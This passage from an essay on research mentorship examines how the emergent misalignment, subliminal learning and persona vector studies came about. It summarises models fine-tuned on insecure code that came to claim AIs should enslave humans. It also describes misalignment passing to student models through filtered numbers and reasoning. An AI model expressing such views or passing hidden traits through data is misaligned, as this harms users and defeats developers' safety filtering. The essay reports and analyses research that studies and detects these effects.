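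Pairs differ in ability, so the sprint favours strong researchers as well as lucky ones. It doesn't reward earlier experience, and five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little interpretability before. But a two-week project tests research ability much more directly than a CV does, so a group without experience could still be unusually talented.

Of the people Nanda turned down that summer, five found other mentors in the same cohort as a result of taking part in the sprint, and eight to ten wrote papers based on their sprint projects with his help. Other mentors have started to rely on the sprint too. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him at Google DeepMind, interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Nanda's selection may therefore have contributed to good papers from Conmy's stream, and comparing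 the two streams would understate the sprint's effect.

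## The emergent misalignment paper of 2025 and the part played by luck

The emergent misalignment paper of February 2025, the best-known recent result from Owain Evans's group, grew out of an experiment that the group had tried once and shelved. Jan Betley, who went back to it, thinks the team was very lucky. A strict rule about ending weak projects early might have prevented the paper.

### What the paper found

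In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis.

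The model gave misaligned answers, meaning malicious or harmful ones, 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected because they brought out the effect. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Otherwise it mostly answered like the ordinary GPT-4o, which gave practically no misaligned answers in thousands of samples.

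The researchers then varied the training data to find out what caused the effect. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the paper, summarised the results on the eight questions:

| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw not mentioned | 20% |
| Secure code in reply to almost the same requests | 1–2% at most |
| Insecure code that the user asks for and gives a reason for | Almost none |
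| Compliance with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Almost none |

In the third row, which is the most informative, the assistant still writes insecure code but no longer deceives anyone, and the effect mostly disappears. Evans's explanation is that a helpful assistant would rarely slip a flaw into a novice's code, but a malicious one would. Training can therefore make the flawed code more likely by making the assistant more malicious in general, and nothing in the data discourages this.

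A later experiment with base models, which predict text but have not been trained as assistants, fits this explanation. Betley and colleagues trained the models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and 6% of the time with neutral labels.

Some readers disputed the interpretation. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* (2025) argued that the training had damaged the model's restraint rather than given it bad aims. GPT-4o judged the altered model's answers far more likely to be human writing than its own. Another critic pointed out that on the larger set of questions, the insecure-code model's rate was 5.7%, hardly above the jailbroken model's 5.2%. The claim that the two differ therefore depends on the eight selected questions and on other tests.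 In one of those tests, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, which a model that had merely lost its restraint should not do.

*Nature* published an extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), on 14 January 2026. It reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases and covered the studies other groups had done in the meantime.

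### An experiment tried twice

The story begins with "Tell Me About Yourself", a paper on whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. The team submitted it to ICLR for the 1 October 2024 deadline. It was good enough to publish, and ICLR later chose it as a spotlight paper, but the team spent more than three months strengthening it before publishing it.

Most of that effort went into studying whether a model can report that it has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The group also had a backlog of failed experiments. One of them, which Evans had suggested, was to train a model on insecure code from an older Anthropic paper and test whether the model knows that it writes insecure code. The first attempt had failed because OpenAI's checks rejected the training file. Betley gave the experiment low priority and worked on other things for a month before returning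 to it.

This time Betley got a trained model and could talk to it. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, so it had some awareness that it wrote insecure code. Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself at about 40 out of 100, much lower than the original model rated itself. He says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code.

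Evans remembers this step as more deliberate. He told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that the alignment question was in a way another test of self-awareness and that the team was curious about it. Both accounts may be partly true, but Betley's seems more reliable because he was the one talking to the model and his account is less flattering to himself.

Betley mentioned the odd score to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. They could reasonably have stopped there, because a well-behaved model would also have refused. Instead they asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

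Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy training on one narrow task can leave a model incoherent on everything else, and random answers will occasionally be nasty. The team spent a lot of time comparing the model with others to rule out this explanation.

### How close the team came to missing it

Betley lists seven points at which the discovery could have failed:

- The team could have published "Tell Me About Yourself" straight after submitting it.
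- It could have spent only a few weeks on extra experiments, and the insecure-code experiment would not have reached the top of his list.
- He could have given up on it after the first failure.
- He could have ended up with a smaller training set. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak.
- He might not have asked the model about its alignment.
- Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested checking whether the low score meant anything.
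- The question about three thoughts could have drawn only normal answers. In its final wording it draws a misaligned one about 5% of the time, and Betley is sure he didn't ask it anything like 100 times.

The choice of model was also lucky. GPT-4o showed the effect more clearly than any other model in the original study. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for answers in code.

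These near misses aren't equally important. If a model gives misaligned answers to a question 5% of the time, asking it ten times produces at least one such answer 40% of the time, and asking it twenty times does so 64% of the time. Asking two dozen different questions from the larger set, once each, would have produced at least one over 75% of the time. Seeing a misaligned answer therefore took only a little luck. It was much less likely that anyone would ask a model trained on code what it thought of humans.

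### How far it is a fellowship result

MATS names only one of the paper's eight authors as a fellow: Daniel Tan, then a doctoral student at University College London. He shares first authorship with Betley and with Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Betley worked at Truthful AI, the non-profit that Evans founded, and MATS does not name him or Sztyber-Betley as a fellow.

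The dates also suggest that the discovery came before the fellowship. Tan (2026) says in *How I made my career choices* that he took part in MATS 7.0 and its extension. MATS ran its third cohort in winter 2022–23 and has run two a year since, so the seventh was in winter 2024–25, and its main phase would have begun around January. Betley had probably already seen the strange answers by then. "Tell Me About Yourself" came out that month, and it included the insecure-code model and a footnote speculating that such models were more likely to lie.

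So MATS deserves some credit for establishing the result, but little for finding it. Tan's equal first authorship suggests that his share of the work was large. By 1 March 2025 he had also helped publish a list of open problems in emergent misalignment, and that October he helped publish a method for reducing it by telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. This paper brought Evans's total to three in the earlier count of well-known MATS papers. Including it is fair as a measure of his group's success but generous as a measure of what he does for fellows.

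Evans proposed the question for the original experiment and chose its data. But nobody had asked the question that the paper answers, and Evans says no theory led the team to look for the effect. Betley made the decisive observation, with Sztyber-Betley's help. There is no record of how often Evans gave feedback, but the most important advice came from Betley's wife, who was not supervising him. As in the reversal curse work, OpenAI's fine-tuning service made experiments quick to repeat. The team abandoned nothing important, and the breakthrough came when it returned to something it had set aside.

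Betley already had a strong record, as first author of the paper he was trying to improve. Tan's timing matters more here than his earlier record, because he joined Evans that winter, when the group had an unexplained anomaly and needed people to test it. Another mentor might have supervised him just as well without having anything comparable to offer.

### The follow-ups from Nanda's stream and OpenAI

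Two of Neel Nanda's MATS fellows, Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, published a follow-up on 13 June 2025, less than four months after the original. (Edward Turner is not the Alexander Turner who mentors another MATS stream.) They wanted a better model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. The best open model in the original paper was misaligned only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

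In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent 99% of the time. The effect appeared in all nine open models they tested, including one with 0.5 billion parameters. It also appeared when they restricted training to a very small change in one layer, which makes the cause much easier to isolate.

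Soligo wrote the sports and finance data and ran the comparisons between models, Turner found the minimal change, and Mia Taylor, whom MATS doesn't list as a fellow, supplied the medical data. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan advised them throughout. The question came from Evans's group, so the follow-up is weak evidence of whether Nanda or his fellows choose good problems. It does show that they quickly recognised an important result and saw what was slowing work on it.

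A commenter objected that the new setup made the task easier, because bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is. The fellows replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to advice about murdering a husband was still a big step. They acknowledged in their post that the standard measure doesn't capture how broad the misalignment is.

Later papers have continued to use their datasets. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used all three, along with the fellows' test settings, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) was still using them in July 2026. Soligo and Turner also went on to study why the effect happens. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they and their colleagues looked inside models that they had altered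 only slightly, and found that separately trained models represent misalignment in similar ways. That approach resembles the earlier work on refusal in the same stream. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn to give only the narrow bad advice, but that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable and efficient solution.

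OpenAI's team published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) eleven days after Turner and Soligo's first follow-up. They reproduced the result with insecure code and extended it to wrong answers in eight other fields, from law to car maintenance. They also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. Because a score carries little information, they suspect that training brings out something already present in the model.

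They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Cunningham's group had applied to two small models in 2023. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered models. The feature also became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared, so it might serve as an early warning.

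The effect was easy to reverse in their tests. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%. Evans has since become more cautious about such remedies. He told 80,000 Hours that several of them make a model look almost fully aligned on simple questions but leave it misaligned in contexts that resemble the original bad data.

### Luck, the agenda and the researchers' judgement

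Luck is the best-supported explanation for how the discovery began. Betley and Evans both describe an accident, and the team's conference slides call it a coincidental discovery. The people Evans's team asked to predict the result did not expect it. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) cited this against commentators who claimed afterwards to have expected the result. If informed people couldn't predict it, no mentor could have put it on a list of promising questions, however good their taste.

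But luck alone doesn't explain why the same group keeps making accidental discoveries. Two people found the reversal curse while working on another project with Evans. More recently, his group trained models to answer with 19th-century names for birds, and some of the models began to behave as if it were the 19th century. Evans says the group found this by accident too. Different junior researchers discovered the reversal curse and emergent misalignment, which suggests the cause is something the group does rather than one unusually observant person.

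One plausible candidate is the agenda. Testing out-of-context reasoning means routinely asking a model about things outside its narrow training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model on code for any other reason would normally test it on code. A made-up calculation shows how much such a habit could matter. If a discovery needs seven steps to go right, and each does so 70% of the time, its chance is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. A group that pursues ten such lines of work has a chance of

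1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

of making at least one discovery. Any particular discovery would still look like a fluke to the people who made it.

OpenAI's follow-up paper contains some evidence that few researchers were looking in the right place. The company's researchers found that a GPT-4o model without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't asked about it. They hadn't known this, and they think it is probably another case of training having broader effects than intended. Evans says something similar happened with internal models at Anthropic. Both companies have far more staff than Truthful AI but hadn't noticed these related problems in their own models.

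The researchers' judgement mattered most after the odd answer appeared. Language models often give strange answers, and a model's rating of its own alignment is not good evidence about its behaviour. Betley was surprised enough to mention the answer, and he and Sztyber-Betley kept investigating after the first check came back normal. Evans then treated the result as a possible artefact until the controls ruled that out. Evans deserves some credit for research taste in Nanda's sense, though Betley showed it first.

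The effects of the agenda and the researchers' judgement are hard to separate because both would lead a group to find more anomalies. It would help to know how many other odd answers the group investigated and how many of those led to a finding. If most did, that would suggest its members are good at recognising promising anomalies, whereas many failures would suggest that they mainly try more things than other groups do.

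## Subliminal learning and persona vectors from Anthropic's fellows (2025)

Owain Evans was also a mentor on a paper about subliminal learning, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program on 22 July 2025. Other fellows in the programme published a paper on persona vectors soon afterwards. Projects there start with a mentor's pitch, which affects how much credit the mentor should get for the research question.

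### Pitches and outcome figures

Anthropic set up the programme after its researchers completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in a year. Anthropic gave the debate paper as one example. In *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, the company offered fellows project ideas, weekly research meetings and discussions on Slack.

Under the pitch system, the question behind a project usually starts with a mentor, as in Evans's MATS stream. But fellows choose among the pitches, so their judgement matters more than it would if mentors assigned the projects. If a fellow hears ten pitches, two of which would lead to a strong paper, she has a 20% chance of picking one of those two at random. If she can first rule out half of the eight weak pitches, her chance rises to two in six, or 33%. Ruling out weak pitches takes some research taste, even if she never proposes a question herself.

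Anthropic has published two sets of figures on what happens to fellows, one in its advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 and the other in its call for applicants in autumn 2026.

| | Earlier advert | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the figures cover | "Previous cohorts" | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| Papers | Over 80% produced papers | Over 65% have published work from their fellowship |
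| Jobs at Anthropic | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time |

This is not good evidence of a decline, because the 80% is probably based on very few people. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes it to the first cohort, and a later version of the advert, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts". Anthropic had planned 10 to 15 places for the first cohort, so 80% would be 8 to 12 people, and one paper more or less would change the share by 7 to 10 points. Those fellows also had six months, compared with four for later ones.

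The 65% covers everyone so far, probably including people who finished recently. If 40 of the 200 had not yet had time to publish, the rate among the other 160 would be 81% (130 of 160). Producing a paper may also be easier than publishing one.

The job figures differ because not everyone who receives an offer accepts it. If 42% of fellows received offers and 85% of those accepted, 36% would have joined, so the two figures could be consistent. Hiring also depends on how many researchers Anthropic needs. Anthropic tells applicants that doing well in the programme may show they would be a good fit for a job, so the fellowship is partly a long job trial.

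### What subliminal learning is

Developers often use distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. They may first filter those outputs to remove anything harmful. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may not be enough, because a student can pick up a trait from data unrelated to it.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers prompted a GPT-4.1 model to love owls. This was the teacher.
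2. They had the teacher write sequences of numbers, and kept only outputs that matched a strict format.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the prompt about owls, on these numbers.
4. They asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, the students named their teacher's favourite over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control matters because any training on numbers might shift a model's preferences a little.

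The team originally planned to use eagles but switched to owls because owls had fewer associations that could add noise, according to the notes for the podcast interview *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code, as in the emergent misalignment paper. The researchers had it write out its reasoning on maths problems and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. A student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Misalignment could also pass through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

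Subliminal learning mostly disappears when the teacher and student have different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, for example, didn't pass its traits on to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and the researchers think OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. Some traits didn't transfer at all. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion of the forum version that they had tried and failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth. Cloud told Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, that developers need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings.

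### Why it might happen

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this could work. Both start at zero. The model's preference for owls is a + b, and its tendency to write a certain number is a. Training it to prefer owls raises a and b to 1, which brings the preference to 2 and the tendency to 1. A student that starts from the same zeros and copies only the tendency raises a to 1 and leaves b alone. Its preference for owls rises to 1, although it never saw anything about owls. In a different model, the tendency might depend on a third parameter, c, and copying it would then change c and leave the preference for owls at zero.

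Cloud and colleagues proved something more general. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ. Let J(x) describe how the model's output on input x changes when its parameters change. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, averaged over whatever inputs the researchers chose, it moves in the direction

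S = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ]

and the overlap between its step and the teacher's is

S · Δ = E[‖J(x)Δ‖²] ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because J then differs between them.

A commenter objected that the theorem proves very little, since an overlap of zero would also satisfy it. One of the researchers defended the theorem as informative but agreed that it was limited. It covers a single training step, assumes the student is trained on the teacher's exact probabilities rather than text, and doesn't cover filtered data. He added that from the theorem alone he "would not have predicted our results".

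*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, offered a more specific explanation called token entanglement. A model's last layer scores a very large vocabulary using a much shorter list of activations, so unrelated tokens share some of the same activity. Making "owl" more likely therefore also makes certain numbers more likely, and training on those numbers could make "owl" more likely.

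A reader who repeated the owl experiment found some evidence for this. After training, his student model named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. It also named the owl as its least favourite animal about 1% of the time, up from less than 0.0005%, and became more likely to choose "owl" when he asked for any three-letter word. So the training may partly have made the model more likely to write a particular word, rather than giving it a preference. It's harder to see how a few entangled words could make a model give harmful answers to many different questions. When *Nature* published the paper, the researchers still regarded the mechanism as unclear.

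### Who proposed it

Cloud and Minh Le were the two fellows. Anthropic names Samuel Marks, one of its researchers, and Evans among their mentors. Evans, who worked at Truthful AI and UC Berkeley, was an exception in a programme whose mentors mostly come from Anthropic's staff.

None of the four claimed the idea in the paper's announcement or in the forum discussion. The notes for Le's interview cover the change from eagles to owls and his move from independent research to the fellowship and then to a job at Anthropic, but not where the idea came from. Brodsky and Turner both call Cloud the lead author, but the author order doesn't show whose idea it was, because he and Le contributed equally and drew the order at random.

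Under the pitch system, the idea would most likely have come from Marks or Evans. Evans's group had the misaligned models that made the result important for safety, and three of its earlier co-authors, Jan Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and James Chua, worked on the paper. The experiment also resembles the group's earlier work on out-of-context reasoning.

Cloud may have contributed more to the question than a typical fellow, because he had already worked on distillation in Alexander Turner's MATS stream, which he co-mentored after his own fellowship there. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a paper from that stream with Cloud and Turner as its last two authors, studied students that learned from a model trained to suppress unwanted knowledge. Those students started from random parameters and picked up the teacher's behaviour. After that work, he could easily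 have wondered what else a student would copy if it started from the same model as its teacher.

The paper may therefore combine Cloud's interest in distillation with Evans's interest in what models learn by accident during training. This is a guess based on their earlier work, and there is even less evidence about Marks's and Le's parts in the idea.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, who came to the programme from the University of Texas at Austin, led the persona vectors paper. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes it as joint work with researchers at Anthropic, UC Berkeley, Constellation and Truthful AI. One co-author, Andy Arditi, had led the refusal direction paper.

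A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, excessive agreeableness or a habit of making things up. The researchers calculate it much as others had calculated steering vectors and the refusal direction, by taking the difference between the model's average activations h when its answers show the trait and when they don't:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

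The vector has two main uses. Calculating h · v shows how far a new activation h points along v, which gives a warning if the model is drifting towards the trait. Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations pushes the model away from the trait.

According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, the main result is that developers can use these directions to identify, monitor and control traits, whether they come from a user's prompt or are a side effect of training. This connects the paper to emergent misalignment, since a developer who tracked the vector for malice during training might notice it before users did.

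The basic technique behind persona vectors wasn't new, but the paper added a way to apply it to many character traits. This is weaker evidence of unusual taste in choosing the question than a surprising finding would be. Still, as with the refusal paper, a familiar idea in a convenient form can be very useful to other researchers.

### The project that stopped in May 2025

Before the persona vectors paper came out, Arditi and his colleagues had studied a closely related question under Jack Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher. They wanted to find out what changes inside a model when it becomes emergently misaligned. They began in May 2025 and were excited about the direction, but stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done similar work, later published by Wang and colleagues. They described their findings in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

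The researchers had trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and measured the average change in its activations just before it began to answer. In each layer they studied, they picked the 200 features most closely aligned with this change and examined them by hand and with Claude's help.

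Some features were easy to interpret. One in the Llama model was active on prompts for a model to play an evil character without safeguards, and strengthening it made the model write fantasies about mass destruction. In each model, the team chose ten features that seemed relevant to misalignment and switched them off. This made misaligned answers much rarer and left the model coherent, but some misaligned answers remained, so the ten features explain only part of the effect.

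A commenter asked whether the results came from a single training run. They did, so the team repeated the fine-tuning three times for each model, and the results held up fairly well. In the Llama model, 145 of the top 200 features were the same in all three runs, and in Qwen, 158 were. If each run had picked 200 features at random out of 131,000, the expected overlap would be practically zero.

Puzzlingly, training on good medical advice also strengthened many of the features, though less than training on bad advice did. The team guessed, with very little confidence, that ordinary safety training suppresses these features so strongly that any further training brings some of them back.

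The fellows stopped the project because OpenAI had reached the finding first, and their own work had partly confirmed it on models that anyone can download. Neel Nanda's two-week reviews are meant to catch weak ideas, and such a review would probably have led the fellows to continue, since the features were interpretable and affected the model as expected. Their decision depended on knowing what other researchers were doing, which Nanda includes in the "strategic picture" part of research taste. Lindsey may have helped with that, but nobody has recorded who learned of OpenAI's work or how.

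Other groups in a similar position kept going. Cunningham's group finished its sparse autoencoder paper even though Anthropic was working on the same method, and the reversal curse paper became the standard reference for an effect that two other groups found at about the same time. But Arditi's team had less chance of producing the better-known version. OpenAI's autoencoder had about 16 times as many features and was trained on 200 times as much text. OpenAI also worked on GPT-4o, the model in which emergent misalignment was clearest, and fellows couldn't access its internals.

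Open models would have been the fellows' main advantage, since other researchers could build on them directly. The team did share its autoencoders, which Neuronpedia, an online library for exploring features, lists under Arditi's name with a September 2025 release date (*Llama3.1-8B-IT*, 2025). By stopping, the team gave up a full paper, but it still released the most reusable part of the work.

It isn't clear whether persona vectors grew out of the abandoned project, though both concern how a model's character changes during training. The abandoned project looked for whichever features had changed and then worked out what they meant, while persona vectors start from a trait that the researcher names. Persona vectors don't need an autoencoder trained on 500 million activations, so they take much less compute to apply to a new model. If Arditi did carry the question over, this would be another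 case of fellows dropping a method while keeping the question, as happened with refusal.

### The five questions

| | Subliminal learning | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the question? | Unclear; perhaps a mentor's pitch, perhaps Cloud's work on distillation | Unclear; the technique was already familiar |
| Who made the decisive observation? | Cloud, Le or a colleague noticed that a trait survived in filtered numbers | Probably no single observation |
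| How fast did feedback come? | Weekly meetings and Slack under the programme's rules | The same |
| What was dropped? | Eagles, and a trait that didn't transfer | A related project, if the two were connected |
| What had the fellows done before? | Cloud had already co-mentored a MATS stream; Le was an independent researcher | Arditi had led the refusal direction paper; Chen was already in academic research |

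The last row is the most informative. Cloud had gone from fellow to co-mentor before he joined Anthropic's programme, so his paper is poor evidence of what a mentor can do for a beginner. Arditi had already produced a breakout result in another programme under other supervisors. A selection effect is therefore more plausible for these two papers than for most of the earlier ones. Anthropic's selection process could also have picked people like them, since it includes technical assessments and a research discussion.

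Le is a partial exception. The notes for his interview describe him only as an independent researcher before the fellowship, yet he contributed equally to the subliminal learning paper. Working beside someone with Cloud's experience may have helped him as much as Marks or Evans did. A partner can answer questions all day, while the programme promised fellows only one research meeting a week, plus discussion on Slack.

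The speed of the work is weak evidence of fast feedback. Anthropic planned for the first fellows to start in mid-March 2025, and the subliminal learning paper came out about 18 weeks later. The experiment was quick to repeat because the data consisted of short lists of numbers and a student model's favourite animal is easy to check. The team could learn from each attempt without waiting for a mentor, much as Evans's earlier fellows could with the reversal curse.

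## Telling a mentor's effect from the choice of fellows

Alex Cloud and Andy Arditi had both done well elsewhere before they worked on Anthropic's programme. If well-known mentors regularly attract people like Cloud and Arditi, their streams will produce more breakout results even if the mentors add nothing.

### How reputation alone could produce clusters

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned working analysis of the program's admissions data. Language models scored the applications, and about 600 people went on to apply to particular streams. Mentors made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. That is about 18 applicants per offer, or five counting only those who reached the mentors. These are averages, and a mentor with a famous paper probably gets far more applications than a little-known one.

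A made-up example shows how much the choice of fellows could matter. Two mentors have one place each. One applicant in 20 is exceptional and has a 30% chance of producing a breakout result under either mentor, while everyone else has a 3% chance. The well-known mentor gets 60 applications and the other gets ten, and both pick an exceptional applicant if they have one. The chance that at least one of the 60 is exceptional is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, compared with 40% for the ten. The well-known mentor therefore has a 29% chance of a breakout result and the other has 14%, even though they are equally good mentors.

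The gap depends on how well mentors can recognise exceptional applicants. If both chose at random, each would have about a 4% chance of getting one. The gap also depends on which mentor applicants prefer. If both mentors want the same exceptional applicant, she will probably choose the well-known one.

Reputation can also bring a mentor more fellows. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS generally accepted prospective mentors whom its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, and the ratings also influenced the number of fellows in each stream. A respected mentor may therefore get more chances at an influential result as well as better applicants. If a lucky first success brings in stronger applicants and more fellows the next year, the mentor's later successes will look like evidence of skill.

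Finally, a mentor's name can help a paper after the research is finished. Researchers are more likely to read a new paper if they recognise its senior author, and a paper with more readers usually gets more citations. Citations are part of what makes a paper a breakout result, so a famous mentor could help produce one without improving the research. This benefits the fellow, but it isn't an effect of the mentor's research taste.

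### Separating the fellow, the mentor and chance

We can write the result of a project as a sum:

result = fellow's contribution + mentor's contribution + chance

The gap between two streams' average results is then the difference between the mentors' effects, plus the difference between their average fellows, plus a difference in luck. Comparing the streams gives only the total. To separate the parts, we need fellows who have worked under more than one mentor.

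In this invented example, a higher score means a better paper:

| Fellow | Under mentor A | Under mentor B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 |
| Q | – | 5 |

A's average is 8 and B's is 5.5, so the raw gap between the mentors is 2.5 points. But P scored 2 points more under A than under B. P is the same person in both streams, so P's ability can't explain that difference, and the mentor effect is 2 points if we ignore chance. The other 0.5 comes from the choice of fellows, because Q scored one point less than P under B, which lowers B's average by half a point.

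If P had never worked under B, we would have only P's score of 8 under A and Q's score of 5 under B. A could be 3 points better than B, P could be 3 points better than Q, or the gap could come partly from each. If each fellow had only one mentor, having a hundred fellows in each stream would average out the luck, but we still couldn't tell whether a stream did better because of its mentor or its fellows.

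Fellows who change mentors can also help us compare two mentors who have had no fellow in common. If P has worked under A and B, and another fellow under B and C, we can compare A with C through B.

Real data would be harder to interpret than the table, partly because of chance. Suppose luck typically moves each score by one point. Even if A and B had the same effect, P's two scores would differ by 2 points or more about one time in six. With eight fellows who had each worked under both mentors, instead of just one, the typical error in the average gap would fall from 1.4 points to 0.5.

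Fellows also improve between projects. If P gained 1 point from experience and worked under B first, A is only 1 point better than B. If P worked under A first, A is 3 points better. We would therefore want some fellows to move from A to B and others from B to A.

The sum also assumes that a mentor helps every fellow equally, which may be wrong. In MATS's working analysis, interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to applicants' mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A fellow could do badly in one stream and well in another because the second suits her better, even if neither mentor is better overall.

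### Fellows on breakout papers under different mentors

Only a few people in the six cases and the earlier count by mentor come close to P's position:

| Researcher | Under one mentor | Under another |
|---|---|---|
| Meg Tong | Reversal curse (Evans) | Sycophancy (Perez) |
| Aidan Ewart | Sparse autoencoders (Sharkey), though not as a MATS fellow | Unlearning, and attacks on internal states (probably Casper) |
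| Andy Arditi | Refusal direction (Nanda and Gurnee) | Persona vectors (Anthropic researchers) |
| Alex Cloud | No paper in the count from his fellowship with Alexander Turner | Subliminal learning (Marks and Evans) |

Tong is the clearest case. Both of her papers came out in 2023, so she had little time to improve between them. Arditi led only the first of his two papers. Cloud doesn't strictly qualify, because he has only one breakout result as a fellow.

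These cases suggest that some fellows do well wherever they go. If Evans's judgement were the only reason for Tong's success, she would have been unlikely to repeat it with Perez. But the mentors may still have made a difference, because Tong, Arditi and Ewart each moved from one successful mentor to another. To estimate what Evans adds, we would need Tong's results under a mentor with no breakout papers.

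The list also leaves out failures. If a fellow wrote a famous paper under Nanda and an ordinary one under someone else, the table would not show that comparison, although it would be the most informative kind. In the invented example, this would mean recording P's 8 and leaving out the 6.

Dan Valentine and John Hughes co-wrote two papers with Perez, and the one on debate had about 12 times as many citations as the one on images that bypass safety training. Because the fellows and the mentor were the same, the gap gives a rough idea of how much chance matters, though some of it comes from the debate paper's greater age.

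If two papers' citations typically differed twelvefold when only the project changed, we would need about 100 fellows who had each worked under the same two mentors to reliably detect that one mentor doubled a paper's citations. This is a rough estimate from a single pair of papers, but three or four fellows are clearly too few.

### What mentors' ratings can show

MATS also has mentors' ratings of their fellows, which cover ordinary projects as well as famous ones. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of the same unsigned MATS working analysis, tested how well application data predicted these ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026. Each fellow's score averaged ratings for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. The application data included coding test results, education and, for the later two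 cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence.

The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings in cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The accompanying text gives the share as less than 25%, but it was higher in two of the three cohorts. Even these figures may be too high, because a regression on so few people fits some chance patterns. Seven measures unrelated to performance would, on average, explain about 11% of the variation among 67 fellows.

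MATS attributes much of the variation in fellows' ratings that applications don't explain to what happens after admission, such as the project and how well the mentor and fellow suit each other. But the unexplained variation also includes everything the application data missed, so it doesn't show that mentors account for most of a fellow's success. Suppose all mentors are identical, and a fellow's rating and application score each equal her ability plus independent chance, with ability and both kinds of chance varying by the same amount. Half of the variation in each measure then comes from ability, so the correlation between them is 0.5 and the application explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in ratings. This is about what MATS found in its latest cohort, even though the example assumes no mentor effect.

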